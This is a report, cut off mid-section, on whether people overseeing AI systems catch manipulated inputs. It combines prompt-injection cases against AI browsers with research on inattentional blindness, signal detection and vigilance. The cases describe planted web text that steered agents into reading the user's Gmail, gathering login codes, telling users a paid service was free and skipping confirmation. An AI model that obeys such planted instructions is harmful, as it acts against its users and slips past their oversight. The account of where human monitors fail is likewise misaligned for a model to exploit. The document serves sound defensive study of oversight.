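# Would human overseers notice manipulated inputs to AI systems?

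## What it means for a person to notice a manipulated input

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) lists spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks, along with catching inaccurate outputs and judging whether outputs are fair. Such manipulation often enters through the input, when someone alters or plants text, an image or other data to change what the system does. An overseer can be anyone responsible for watching, checking or approving what an AI system reads, does or produces, from a radiologist using a diagnostic tool to a traveller whose browser is booking a flight.

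Fellou is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, an October 2025 post from the rival browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib tested Fellou on a page with planted instructions in visible text. The user asked the agent only to open the page. Fellou passed the page's text to its language model together with the user's request, and the agent began following the planted instructions. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed what the browser's sidebar displayed during the task. The agent logged that the page had loaded, that it contained "important instructions", and that the next step was therefore to open the user's Gmail and read the title of a recent email. The planted text also included an order never to ask the user for confirmation.

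A person at that screen could have seen signs of the manipulation in two places, the page and the running list of steps. The demonstration shows that the evidence was visible, but not whether an ordinary user waiting for a page to open would have read it.

### Manipulated inputs, sorted by what a person could see

The Fellou page is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system may follow them as if its user had given them. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses the narrower term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through a resource the attacker controls, such as a web page. This is the kind an overseer might catch, since in direct prompt injection the user is the attacker.

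An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that an AI system misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs, and people in glasses whom a security system misidentified. A forged record is a document or data entry with false content, from which the system then reasons soundly. It need not contain an instruction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built an example in which a tampered medical questionnaire skews an agent's diagnosis. They classify it as prompt injection, and the line between prompt injection and forged records is not sharp.

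Whether an overseer notices a manipulated input depends less on the kind of attack than on how much of it is visible. Some manipulation is completely hidden. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a mock council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, five of them invisible to readers. A person saw a subscription price of £52. Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, so it received both the price and, a few lines later, a request to tell the user that the service was free. Saxton tested only one system, on a page made for the purpose, but real attackers also hide instructions in web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler, one of them a payment scam posing as software documentation, with instructions in parts of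 the page that human visitors don't see.

Other manipulated inputs are hard, but not impossible, for a person to see. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib planted an instruction in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which masks text until a reader clicks on it. Pressing the "summarize" button in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, was enough to make the agent start collecting the user's email address and a login code. In a later test, they used text so faint that people would struggle to see it, and Comet read it from a screenshot.

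Manipulated text can also be visible but inconspicuous. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put harmful instructions inside privacy policies that popped up during ordinary web tasks. They attribute the danger to people focusing on the prominent parts of a display while agents give fine print much the same weight as everything else. Another of their test pages had a visible but easily missed switch already set to enrol the user in a paid membership.

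*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests manipulation at the plainly visible extreme. Its 306 test cases place instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. On certain platforms, these instructions deceived agents with control of a whole computer up to 51% of the time, and browser-only agents up to 100% of the time. Cao and colleagues call such attacks "typically easy for humans to detect". That may well be true for a person who reads the pop-up with suspicion. But the remark is an assumption about people, because the success rates describe agents and the scenario has a user who hands over the task and stops supervising.

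Alterations to adversarial images range from invisible to obvious. Visibility is a poor measure for forged records, because an overseer can clearly see a false answer in a questionnaire and still notice nothing wrong unless they have the true answer for comparison.

### What the overseer has on the screen

The Fellou user could see both the input and the agent's steps, but many arrangements show the overseer less. With a permission prompt, the user allows or refuses a single action before the agent takes it. After the Comet test, Chaikin and Sahib recommended such a prompt before every email an agent sends. The prompt names the action but doesn't necessarily include the text that led the agent to propose it. An overseer may also see only the result. In another scenario from Li and colleagues, a hidden note in a résumé changes how an agent ranks job candidates. A hiring manager who sees only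 the ranking has to infer the tampering from an odd choice of candidate.

The same manipulation can be invisible in one view and obvious in another. A person reading a web page can't see an instruction written in white text on a white background. But if the agent follows that instruction into the user's mailbox, the list of its steps will include an email action unrelated to the task. With a forged questionnaire, the agent's steps look normal, and a person can detect the forgery only by comparing the record with the original. A figure for how often people notice manipulation therefore means little without knowing which view they had.

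### Four points at which detection can fail

An overseer can prevent harm only if the manipulated content appears on their display and they look at it, recognise it as wrong, and act. Gaube and colleagues describe much the same sequence in organisational terms: the information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it, and have both the capability to intervene and a feasible way of doing so.

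Eye tracking in radiology gives some reason to treat the middle steps separately. Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they classified the misses. If the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule, they counted a search error. If it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error, reasoning that the radiologist had not picked the nodule out from its background. If the radiologist looked for longer but still didn't report the nodule, they counted a decision error, because the radiologist had apparently seen it and judged it harmless. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

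The exact split deserves little weight. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the traditional view that the three kinds of miss occur about equally often across images of bone, breast and lung. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* notes that a single time limit may misclassify some misses, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. On either set of figures, though, most misses happened after the eyes had reached the target.

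The scheme also fits the Fellou sidebar fairly well. One user never looks at the list of steps, another skims the line about Gmail without taking it in, and a third reads it properly but assumes there is a reason for it. All three miss the attack. A brighter sidebar would help the first user and possibly the second, but not the third.

A person who notices a manipulated input may still fail to act. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the conditions for acting, and the person also needs enough time. The Comet attack needed no further input once the user had pressed the button, so a user who noticed it would have had to interrupt the agent mid-run. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, partly because that person may lack control over the system.

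Researchers also differ over what counts as noticing. Li and colleagues asked participants after their tasks whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. For their stricter measure, participants also had to describe the attack correctly. The looser measure may include people who were only bothered by an awkward sentence. Neither measure shows that a person would have stopped the agent.

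### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

An overseer has to judge from uncertain evidence whether an input has been manipulated, and can either miss a manipulated item or flag a clean one. The hit rate is the share of manipulated items the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items they flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study such judgements, derives both rates from two quantities: sensitivity, or how well the person can tell the two kinds of item apart, and the criterion, or how much evidence the person needs before flagging an item. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI. Benk and Miller (2026) use it to examine how interface design shifts a user's threshold for accepting an AI system's output.

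In the simplest version every item produces some amount of suspicion. Clean items scatter around a low average in a bell curve, manipulated items scatter equally widely around a higher one, and the overseer flags whatever exceeds the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the formula:

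d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 items, of which 10 are manipulated, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The overseer catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′, the difference between them, is about 2.49. If the same overseer tires of chasing false alarms and demands stronger evidence, the false-alarm rate might drop to 1%. With d′ still at 2.49 and z(0.01) at −2.33, z(hit rate) must be about 0.16, which means a hit rate of about 56%.

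| | Looser criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 80% | about 56% |
| Manipulated items caught, of 10 | 8 | 5 or 6 |
| Clean items flagged, of 990 | about 50 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 14% | about 36% |

Twice as many manipulated items get through under the stricter criterion, even though the overseer is no worse at telling good items from bad. An overseer might still be tempted to adopt it, because roughly six in seven flags under the looser criterion are false alarms.

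Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of how well an overseer detects manipulation. The looser overseer is right about 949 items in 1,000 and the stricter one about 986, while a person who approves everything unread is right about 990. A test made up only of manipulated items misleads in the opposite direction, since anyone who flags everything scores 100%. OECS therefore requires a detection test to include both manipulated and unmanipulated items. An overseer who sees only the page has zero sensitivity to an instruction that is completely hidden, so their hit rate can rise only as much as their false-alarm rate does.

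### Names for lapses of attention

Several terms from psychology and security describe ways people fail to notice things in practice. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task, as in the well-known experiments with a person in a gorilla suit. The vigilance decrement is the drop in detection the longer a person watches for infrequent signals. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Satisfaction of search, which psychologists also call subsequent search misses, is missing another target after finding one.

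Automation bias is accepting an automated system's output instead of checking it, even when the output is wrong. Approval fatigue is when a person scrutinises permission prompts less as they answer more of them. An organisation can measure these lapses with planted test items, which are items it knows to be manipulated or faulty and slips into real work to see whether the overseer catches them.

### Looking for tampering and doing another job

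A person told to look for tampering can still miss it. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, observe that editors hunting for typos and customs officers hunting for contraband almost inevitably miss some, even though they usually know very well what they are looking for. Someone using an agent to answer email or pick a candidate may never even think to look for tampering. Li and colleagues describe the user's thinking as moving from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

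The two situations also call for different measurements. A searcher can judge hundreds of items, clean and manipulated, which gives a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a value of d′. Telling searchers that tampering is likely may loosen their criterion, which raises hits and false alarms together. A person absorbed in other work can be surprised only a few times, because once asked about anything odd, that person becomes a searcher. Li and colleagues therefore told participants to concentrate on their tasks and asked about anomalies only after the tasks were over. Such an experiment measures the share of people or cases in which somebody noticed, often without a false-alarm rate for comparison.

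Many people who supervise AI agents fall somewhere in between. They know they should keep an eye on the agent, but they want the task finished. For them, the hit rate from a search experiment is probably an upper limit. The share of people who notice in a surprise experiment may underestimate how often a trained reviewer whose only job is to look would notice.

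## Experiments on unexpected objects in plain view

Most of what psychologists know about whether people notice odd things they aren't looking for comes from experiments with a single surprise. The experimenter gives participants an absorbing task, introduces something unannounced while they work, and then asks whether they noticed it.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, the psychologists who coined the term inattentional blindness, flashed a cross on a screen for a fifth of a second and asked participants which of its arms was longer. After a few such trials, another object appeared with the cross, and the experimenter asked participants whether they had seen anything else. In the script for this task from JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, anyone who says yes must also describe the object and its position. Participants then did more trials knowing that something might appear. Finally,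 they ignored the cross and only looked for the object, which checked that the object was visible to a person looking for it.

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises Mack and Rock's results. When participants were looking at the cross and the unexpected object appeared slightly to one side, about 25% missed it. When Mack and Rock swapped the positions, so that the object appeared exactly where participants were looking, about 75% missed it. Participants usually noticed their own name, but not if one letter was changed.

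An overseer usually has longer than a fifth of a second to notice something unexpected. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and colleagues tested an unexpected event that lasted longer. Participants pressed a key whenever one of two basketball teams made a pass, and during the game a woman with an open umbrella walked across the screen for about four seconds. Only 6 of 28 participants reported her, while people who watched the tape without a task always noticed her. But Neisser had superimposed separate films, which made the players and the woman partly transparent, so many psychologists were unsure how far the result applied to ordinary viewing.

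### The gorilla experiment

Simons and Chabris made new 75-second videos in which three players in white and three in black passed basketballs. Around 45 seconds in, a woman either carrying an umbrella or wearing a full gorilla costume spent five seconds walking through the game. Half the videos overlaid separate recordings, as Neisser's had, and the other half showed everyone performing together in front of one camera. Each viewer followed one team and counted either all its passes or, in the harder version, bounce passes and aerial passes separately. They then wrote down their counts and answered up to four increasingly specific questions. The first asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the last asked whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella, whichever had appeared, walk across the screen.

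Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% missed the event. A third of viewers missed it in the ordinary footage, and the transparent footage made it harder to see. Simons and Chabris also filmed a version in which the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, spending nine seconds on screen. Six of 12 new viewers missed it. Viewers who saw the event counted about as accurately as those who didn't, so noticing it had little to do with neglecting the count.

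The familiar summary that half of people miss the gorilla is a fair average, but across the 16 combinations of tape and task, the share of viewers who missed the event ranged from none to 11 in 12. There is no general rate at which people overlook things in plain view, so the 50% figure does not apply directly to overseers of AI systems.

### What changes the rate

A harder task leaves less attention for unexpected events. In Simons and Chabris's experiment, 36% of viewers keeping one count missed the event, compared with 55% of those keeping two. Most of that difference came from the transparent tapes. With ordinary footage, the figures were 29% and 38%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

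Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 articles, describe an experiment in which surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation with a stray swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Of those who simply watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who were counting the movements of two instruments. About nine in ten in each group noticed the suture, so counting mainly made participants less likely to notice the object at the edge.

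Visual aids can have a similar effect. In another experiment in the same review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a misplaced screw and a displaced optic nerve. At least one of these was noticed by 12 of the 17 participants with a standard display, but by only one of the 15 whose display also outlined the anatomy, although the second group steered more accurately. The surgeons who watched the operation video did equally well with and without an overlay, perhaps because they didn't have to operate the equipment themselves. The evidence on overlays is mixed, and most of the groups were small.

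People are also more likely to notice an unexpected object when it resembles what they are tracking. Steven Most and colleagues asked people to track either the black or the white shapes bouncing around a screen and ignore the rest. People tracking black noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and people tracking white noticed the light grey one more often. About 30% missed a red cross, which looked like nothing else on the screen. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found a larger gap with a similar task. When the extra object had the colour participants were following, 29% missed it, and when it had the colour they were ignoring, 87% did.

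This may explain why people missed the gorilla so often. The costume was black, and 73% of viewers following the white team missed it, compared with 42% of those following the black team. Which team viewers followed made little difference to how often they missed the umbrella woman, whose pale clothes matched neither team. By analogy, people browsing the web have learned to filter out pop-ups and advertisements, so an instruction planted in one could be large and bright and still go unnoticed. None of these experiments tested that directly.

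Expecting something helps people notice it, but doesn't necessarily help them notice anything else. In *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons recalls making a sequel in 2010 for viewers who knew that a gorilla would appear. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events. Similarly, warning overseers about one known kind of manipulation might do little to help them notice another.

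People can miss even what they are searching for if the display suddenly changes. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, participants looked for a circle among rings that each had a small gap, and missed it 37% of the time. On the 33rd trial the experimenters widened the gaps, which should have made the circle easy to find, yet 36% of participants still reported that it wasn't there. On later trials with the wide gaps, the miss rate fell to 5%. Participants had apparently adopted a way of searching that suited the difficult displays, and needed a trial to change it.

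### Radiologists and the gorilla in the lung

People counting basketball passes are doing an unfamiliar task and have no professional reason to watch for a gorilla. Radiologists, by contrast, inspect images for a living and are responsible for what they miss. Yet in an early experiment reported by the radiologist James Potchen in 2006, about 60% of radiologists reading a chest X-ray failed to notice that one of the patient's collarbones was missing. An overseer faces a similar problem of noticing an absence when someone has deleted a line from a record.

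In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in the CT scans of five patients. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images of the body that the reader scrolls through. Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last stack. National Geographic reported that this stack held 239 images and that the gorilla appeared in five consecutive ones, fading in until it was fully visible in the third and then fading out.

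Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) didn't report the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. Drew and colleagues then gave the same task to 25 people without medical training. They found fewer nodules than the radiologists, and all 25 missed the gorilla.

Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the unexpected object, compared with none of the 25 other participants, which is weak evidence that training helps. If the four who noticed had been distributed at random among the 49 participants, all four would have been radiologists about one time in 20. Hults and colleagues also conclude that the experiment doesn't settle whether expertise affected noticing.

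### Findings that radiologists should report

A radiologist could reasonably argue that ignoring a gorilla does no harm, since it has no medical meaning. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with something a radiologist must report. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked lung nodules in a series of chest scans. The patient in the final scan also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes, even though the questions at the end asked about signs of each condition by name.

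Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists and asked them to tick any abnormalities on a list. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either condition in the normal scan, so the list didn't simply make people tick those two boxes. It may have made them more likely to tick others, since 14 of the 30 apparently reported pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the patient's conditions.

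The two groups viewed the scans in different settings, the second group online, and the results come from only one patient's scans. Still, the difference in setting probably doesn't explain a fall in the miss rate from 66% to 3%. The radiologists were able to recognise the mass, but whether they did depended largely on what they had been asked to look for. Similarly, a user who reads an agent's output only to see whether it has found a cheap flight may miss signs of manipulation.

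Hults and colleagues object that this wasn't a pure test of inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that scans sometimes show other diseases, so they may have paid some attention to that possibility, and anyone who spotted one of the two abnormalities had reason to look for more. This objection matters less for oversight than for theories of attention, because an overseer also usually knows, in a general way, that something could be wrong.

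Eye tracking showed that radiologists who reported the mass had looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, and those who missed it for only half a second, although the evidence for this difference was weak by the researchers' own standard. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes, which fewer people missed, lay inside it with the lungs. Many radiologists may have looked directly at the mass only briefly or not at all. Some of these misses were probably what Kundel and Nodine call search errors, whereas the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it failed at a later stage.

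### What expertise protects against

Radiologists with more experience were no better at noticing the mass. Those who saw it had finished medical school an average of 12.8 years earlier, compared with 12.1 years for those who missed it. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor skill at finding nodules made a detectable difference.

Other comparisons had mixed results. The table shows five from the review by Hults and colleagues, who found the evidence on expertise uncertain overall.

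| Unexpected event | Less experienced people who noticed | More experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 0 of 25 untrained people | 4 of 24 radiologists |
| Gun on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop | about 42% of police trainees | about 67% of experienced officers |
| Disconnected oxygen supply in a video of a resuscitation | 11 of 56 people with basic or no training | 13 of 43 experts |
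| Gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray | 11 of 152 trainee doctors | 23 of 547 anaesthetists |
| Patient's head moving in a video of an operation | 38 of 46 medical students | 13 of 31 anaesthetists |

Experience seems to have helped most with the gun, which police officers learn to watch for. It didn't help people notice the gorilla in the X-ray, and the anaesthetists were much worse than the students at noticing the head movement. Hults and colleagues suggest that experts may be more selective about what they treat as a signal, while students look at more of the scene because they don't yet know what to ignore. Expertise can also free up attention by making the main job easier. On this account, expertise protects people against the dangers they were trained to expect. A programmer who has supervised coding agents for years might spot bad code quickly but be no better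 than a newcomer at noticing an instruction planted in a file.

Organisations probably can't solve the problem by hiring people with unusually good attention. Simons and colleagues pooled 74 samples from 38 articles and found little evidence that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who notices an unexpected object. Hults and colleagues recommend extra review by people with different goals or expectations, who might find the same object relevant.

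### Unseen or unreported

All these rates depend on what people say afterwards, and a person who says "no" may have seen something. They may doubt that it was real or that it counts as unusual, or worry that a "yes" would show they had neglected their task. They may also have forgotten it, but Simons and Chabris thought such rapid forgetting unlikely, partly because people did no better when the experimenter stopped the umbrella video while the woman was still on the screen. Only 7% reported her in that version.

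Nartker and colleagues tested the reporting problem in five experiments with about 25,000 people, each of whom was shown an unexpected object only once. In the first, a red line appeared at the edge of the screen while participants judged the arms of a cross, and 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told participants that there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Among those who had said they noticed nothing, 64% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even people who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

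Because these results are for groups, a 64% success rate could mean either that everyone had a faint impression of the line or that about 27% saw it clearly and the rest guessed. The finding about confident participants counts against the idea that only hesitant people had seen something, but it can't show what any one person saw. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that inattention weakens awareness without abolishing it, though they accept that people might instead have drawn on information they were never conscious of.

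People who missed the object also retained little information about it when the main task was demanding. In the fifth experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. People who denied noticing the shape had a sensitivity, or d′, of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, and did no better than chance on its location. For someone with no preference for either answer, those values mean choosing correctly about 52% and 55% of the time, which is hardly enough for an organisation to base a check on.

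The more useful result for oversight concerns the criterion people apply when they answer. Nartker and colleagues included participants for whom nothing extra appeared and asked them the same question, which gave a false-alarm rate. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people noticed the shape when it was there, and 7% reported something when it wasn't. The researchers measured the criterion with

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

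where zero means no leaning towards either answer and a positive value means a leaning towards "no". With z(0.71) at 0.55 and z(0.073) at −1.45, c is 0.45. If the same people had used a neutral criterion, with d′ still at 2.01, the hit rate would have been about 84% and the false-alarm rate about 16%. Nearly half the misses in that experiment may therefore have come from caution in answering. That calculation takes the bell-curve model at its word, and it carries a price, because false alarms would more than double.

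The wording of a question could greatly affect what an overseer reports. In the experiment with the model cadaver, only 4 of 32 participants said they had noticed anything unusual, but 13 reported the screw or the nerve when the questions named them. Three of the 17 radiologists who reported the breast mass had answered "no" to at least one earlier, more general question. Neither experiment included a version without the unexpected items, so some of the extra reports may have been false alarms or attempts to please the experimenter.

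Simons and Chabris saw almost none of this effect. Only one viewer who answered "no" to the first question reported the event in reply to a later, more specific one. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people don't like to take back an earlier answer. If they are right, it would be better to start with a specific question, such as whether the page contained any text addressed to the AI system, and to let the overseer say how suspicious they are. Counting "unsure" as perceiving a risk, as Li and colleagues did, partly allows for the same caution. A forced choice like the one about the red line is of little use in real work, because the person asking would already have to know that something was there.

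Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, argued that "failing to see" covers several distinct failures that experiments can tell apart. An overseer who had a vague suspicion but kept quiet may report it if asked a better question, whereas one who took in nothing needs a different task or display.

### What a single surprise leaves out

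Trials with no unexpected object, like those Nartker and colleagues ran, are rare in this research. They measure a false-alarm rate for a group, so they can't show how often a particular overseer would flag clean inputs. Because each person gets one surprise in one session, the experiments also can't show what happens after weeks of routine approvals, when real manipulation is rare and most suspicions have proved unfounded. The rate could rise or fall, since an overseer might grow complacent or might learn what a normal page looks like.

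Most of the experiments also use pictures, whereas AI agents take in a lot of text. Readers move through a page line by line and can skip passages, so a rate measured with moving shapes may not apply to text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, came closer to the overseer's situation by planting an out-of-place sentence in a written radiology report. Ninety doctors had three minutes for each of four reports and had to describe any abnormalities and propose a next step. The planted sentence was in the middle of one report's findings. For 44 doctors, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink, and for the other 46 it described a normal eye examination, which doesn't belong in a report on a body scan.

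Among doctors who received the television quote, 75% noticed it, compared with only 22% of those who received the eye examination. In the experiment with black and white shapes, by contrast, people noticed what resembled the things they were following. These results could both hold if resemblance helps people notice an object in a crowded display, but familiar vocabulary makes a sentence easier to pass over once they are reading it. Manipulated text that sounds like the document around it would then be harder to catch, even for a person who reads every line.

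Kates and colleagues never asked directly about the planted sentence, so some doctors may have noticed it and written nothing. They also had no comparison group looking for errors, although colleagues who knew about the insertion found it readily. Of the 43 doctors who marked the sentence, most underlined it, circled it or copied it out, and one wrote "ha, ha, ha" beside it with a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department.

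## Experiments on sustained attention

The gorilla experiments test whether people notice a single event they don't expect. In studies of vigilance, or sustained attention, participants know exactly what to look for, and the difficulty is to keep looking.

Research on sustained attention began in the Second World War, when British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, despite thorough training and an obvious motive to do well. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

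### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth built a task as dull as the radar watch. A six-inch pointer stepped around a blank white face once a second, and participants had to report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements.

Accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which describes how quickly accuracy fell better than how much it fell.

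Some participants had a 30-minute break after the first half hour, and their performance recovered fully. Others watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when they received the only message, which came an hour in and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second board that showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour. They knew to be on high alert and expect more signals then, but this did not affect their performance.

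Telling overseers that their work is important may therefore do little to keep them alert. The telephone message both encouraged the watcher and interrupted the watch, so the experiment can't show that encouragement alone helps. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the benefit to the interruption. They add that Mackworth could also reduce or eliminate the decline by telling people how well they were doing.

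### Which tasks produce a decline, and how large it is

The decline usually levels off after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In very demanding tasks it can start within the first few minutes.

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. People's ability to detect the signal declined slightly during a watch when the signal was something still, such as a spot of light, and declined more when they had to follow something moving, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. But few of the studies had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, so it is hard to say how large the decline was.

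A larger analysis by See and colleagues in 1995, which Klein and Feltmate describe, covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It measured the fall in sensitivity between the first and last parts of a watch, divided by the typical scatter in the scores. The fall averaged 0.71 on this measure, which is substantial but doesn't translate directly into a number of missed signals.

They also sorted the conditions by three features of the task. The first was how fast events arrived, including those that were not signals. The second was whether the watcher had to rely on memory. A watcher can spot the dimmer of two lights by comparing them, but has to remember the usual brightness to notice that both have dimmed. The third was whether the signal was a physical change, such as in brightness or loudness, or depended on symbols such as digits. The table gives the average fall in sensitivity,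 with the number of conditions in brackets.

| Comparison the watcher makes | Pace of events | Physical signals | Symbolic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one display | Slow | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Within one display | Fast | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| With a remembered standard | Slow | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| With a remembered standard | Fast | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

No single feature explains the pattern. A faster pace greatly increased the loss when people compared physical signals with a remembered standard or compared symbols within one display, but not in the other two cases. Someone reading an AI agent's list of steps usually reads symbols at a fairly slow pace and has to remember what the agent was supposed to do. Only three of the 138 conditions resemble that task, which is far too few to estimate the loss for it.

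People detect fewer signals when background events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. They also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, probably because they can't rest between them. Stronger and longer-lasting signals are easier to detect, although extending a signal beyond about four seconds doesn't help further.

Experiments have found contradictory effects of task complexity. In one, people's performance began to decline from the first signal when they monitored three displays at once. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but their detection was far from perfect throughout.

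### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher's hit rate can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter. In studies published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity.

In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile them. He had people listen for either a faint tone inside a burst of noise or a tone slightly louder than usual, with 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four versions, which suggests that people became stricter about what they reported. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate. The 1995 analysis found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

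Some of those losses may be measurement errors. Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 3.0 starts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a hit rate of 75%. Later the watcher adopts a stricter criterion, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the hit rate to 46%. With only 100 clean events in each period, the watcher would raise about one false alarm on average in the first and probably none in the second, too few to tell the rates apart. An experimenter who used 1% for both periods would calculate that d′ had fallen to about 2.2, although it was still 3.0.

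Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group saw only everyday objects as non-targets, while the other also saw some animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. But when the researchers compared the targets with only the animals without four legs, the loss disappeared and the shift in criterion remained. Critics objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses altogether.

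More recent studies vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. If people sometimes stop paying attention altogether, they miss some of even the strongest signals, which lowers the top of the curve.

*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found all three changes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2023) applied it to data from 553 people doing another task and found that an apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses of attention. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) tested 356 people under conditions meant to encourage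 a loss of sensitivity. It found stricter criteria and more lapses, but "decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity".

Sensitivity may sometimes fall, but a stricter criterion for reporting a signal now looks like the more general cause of the decline in detections. As in the surprise experiments, a better question might get a reluctant watcher to report their suspicions, but it wouldn't help a person whose attention was elsewhere when the signal appeared.

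### Why detection falls

The best-known explanation for why attention declines during a task is resource depletion, which holds that watching uses up a limited mental capacity. This fits the finding that fast, demanding tasks often produce larger declines. In a 2023 study, *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to respond to most items and hold back on a few. Their success at holding back fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when demands were high, but stayed at about 65% when demands were low.

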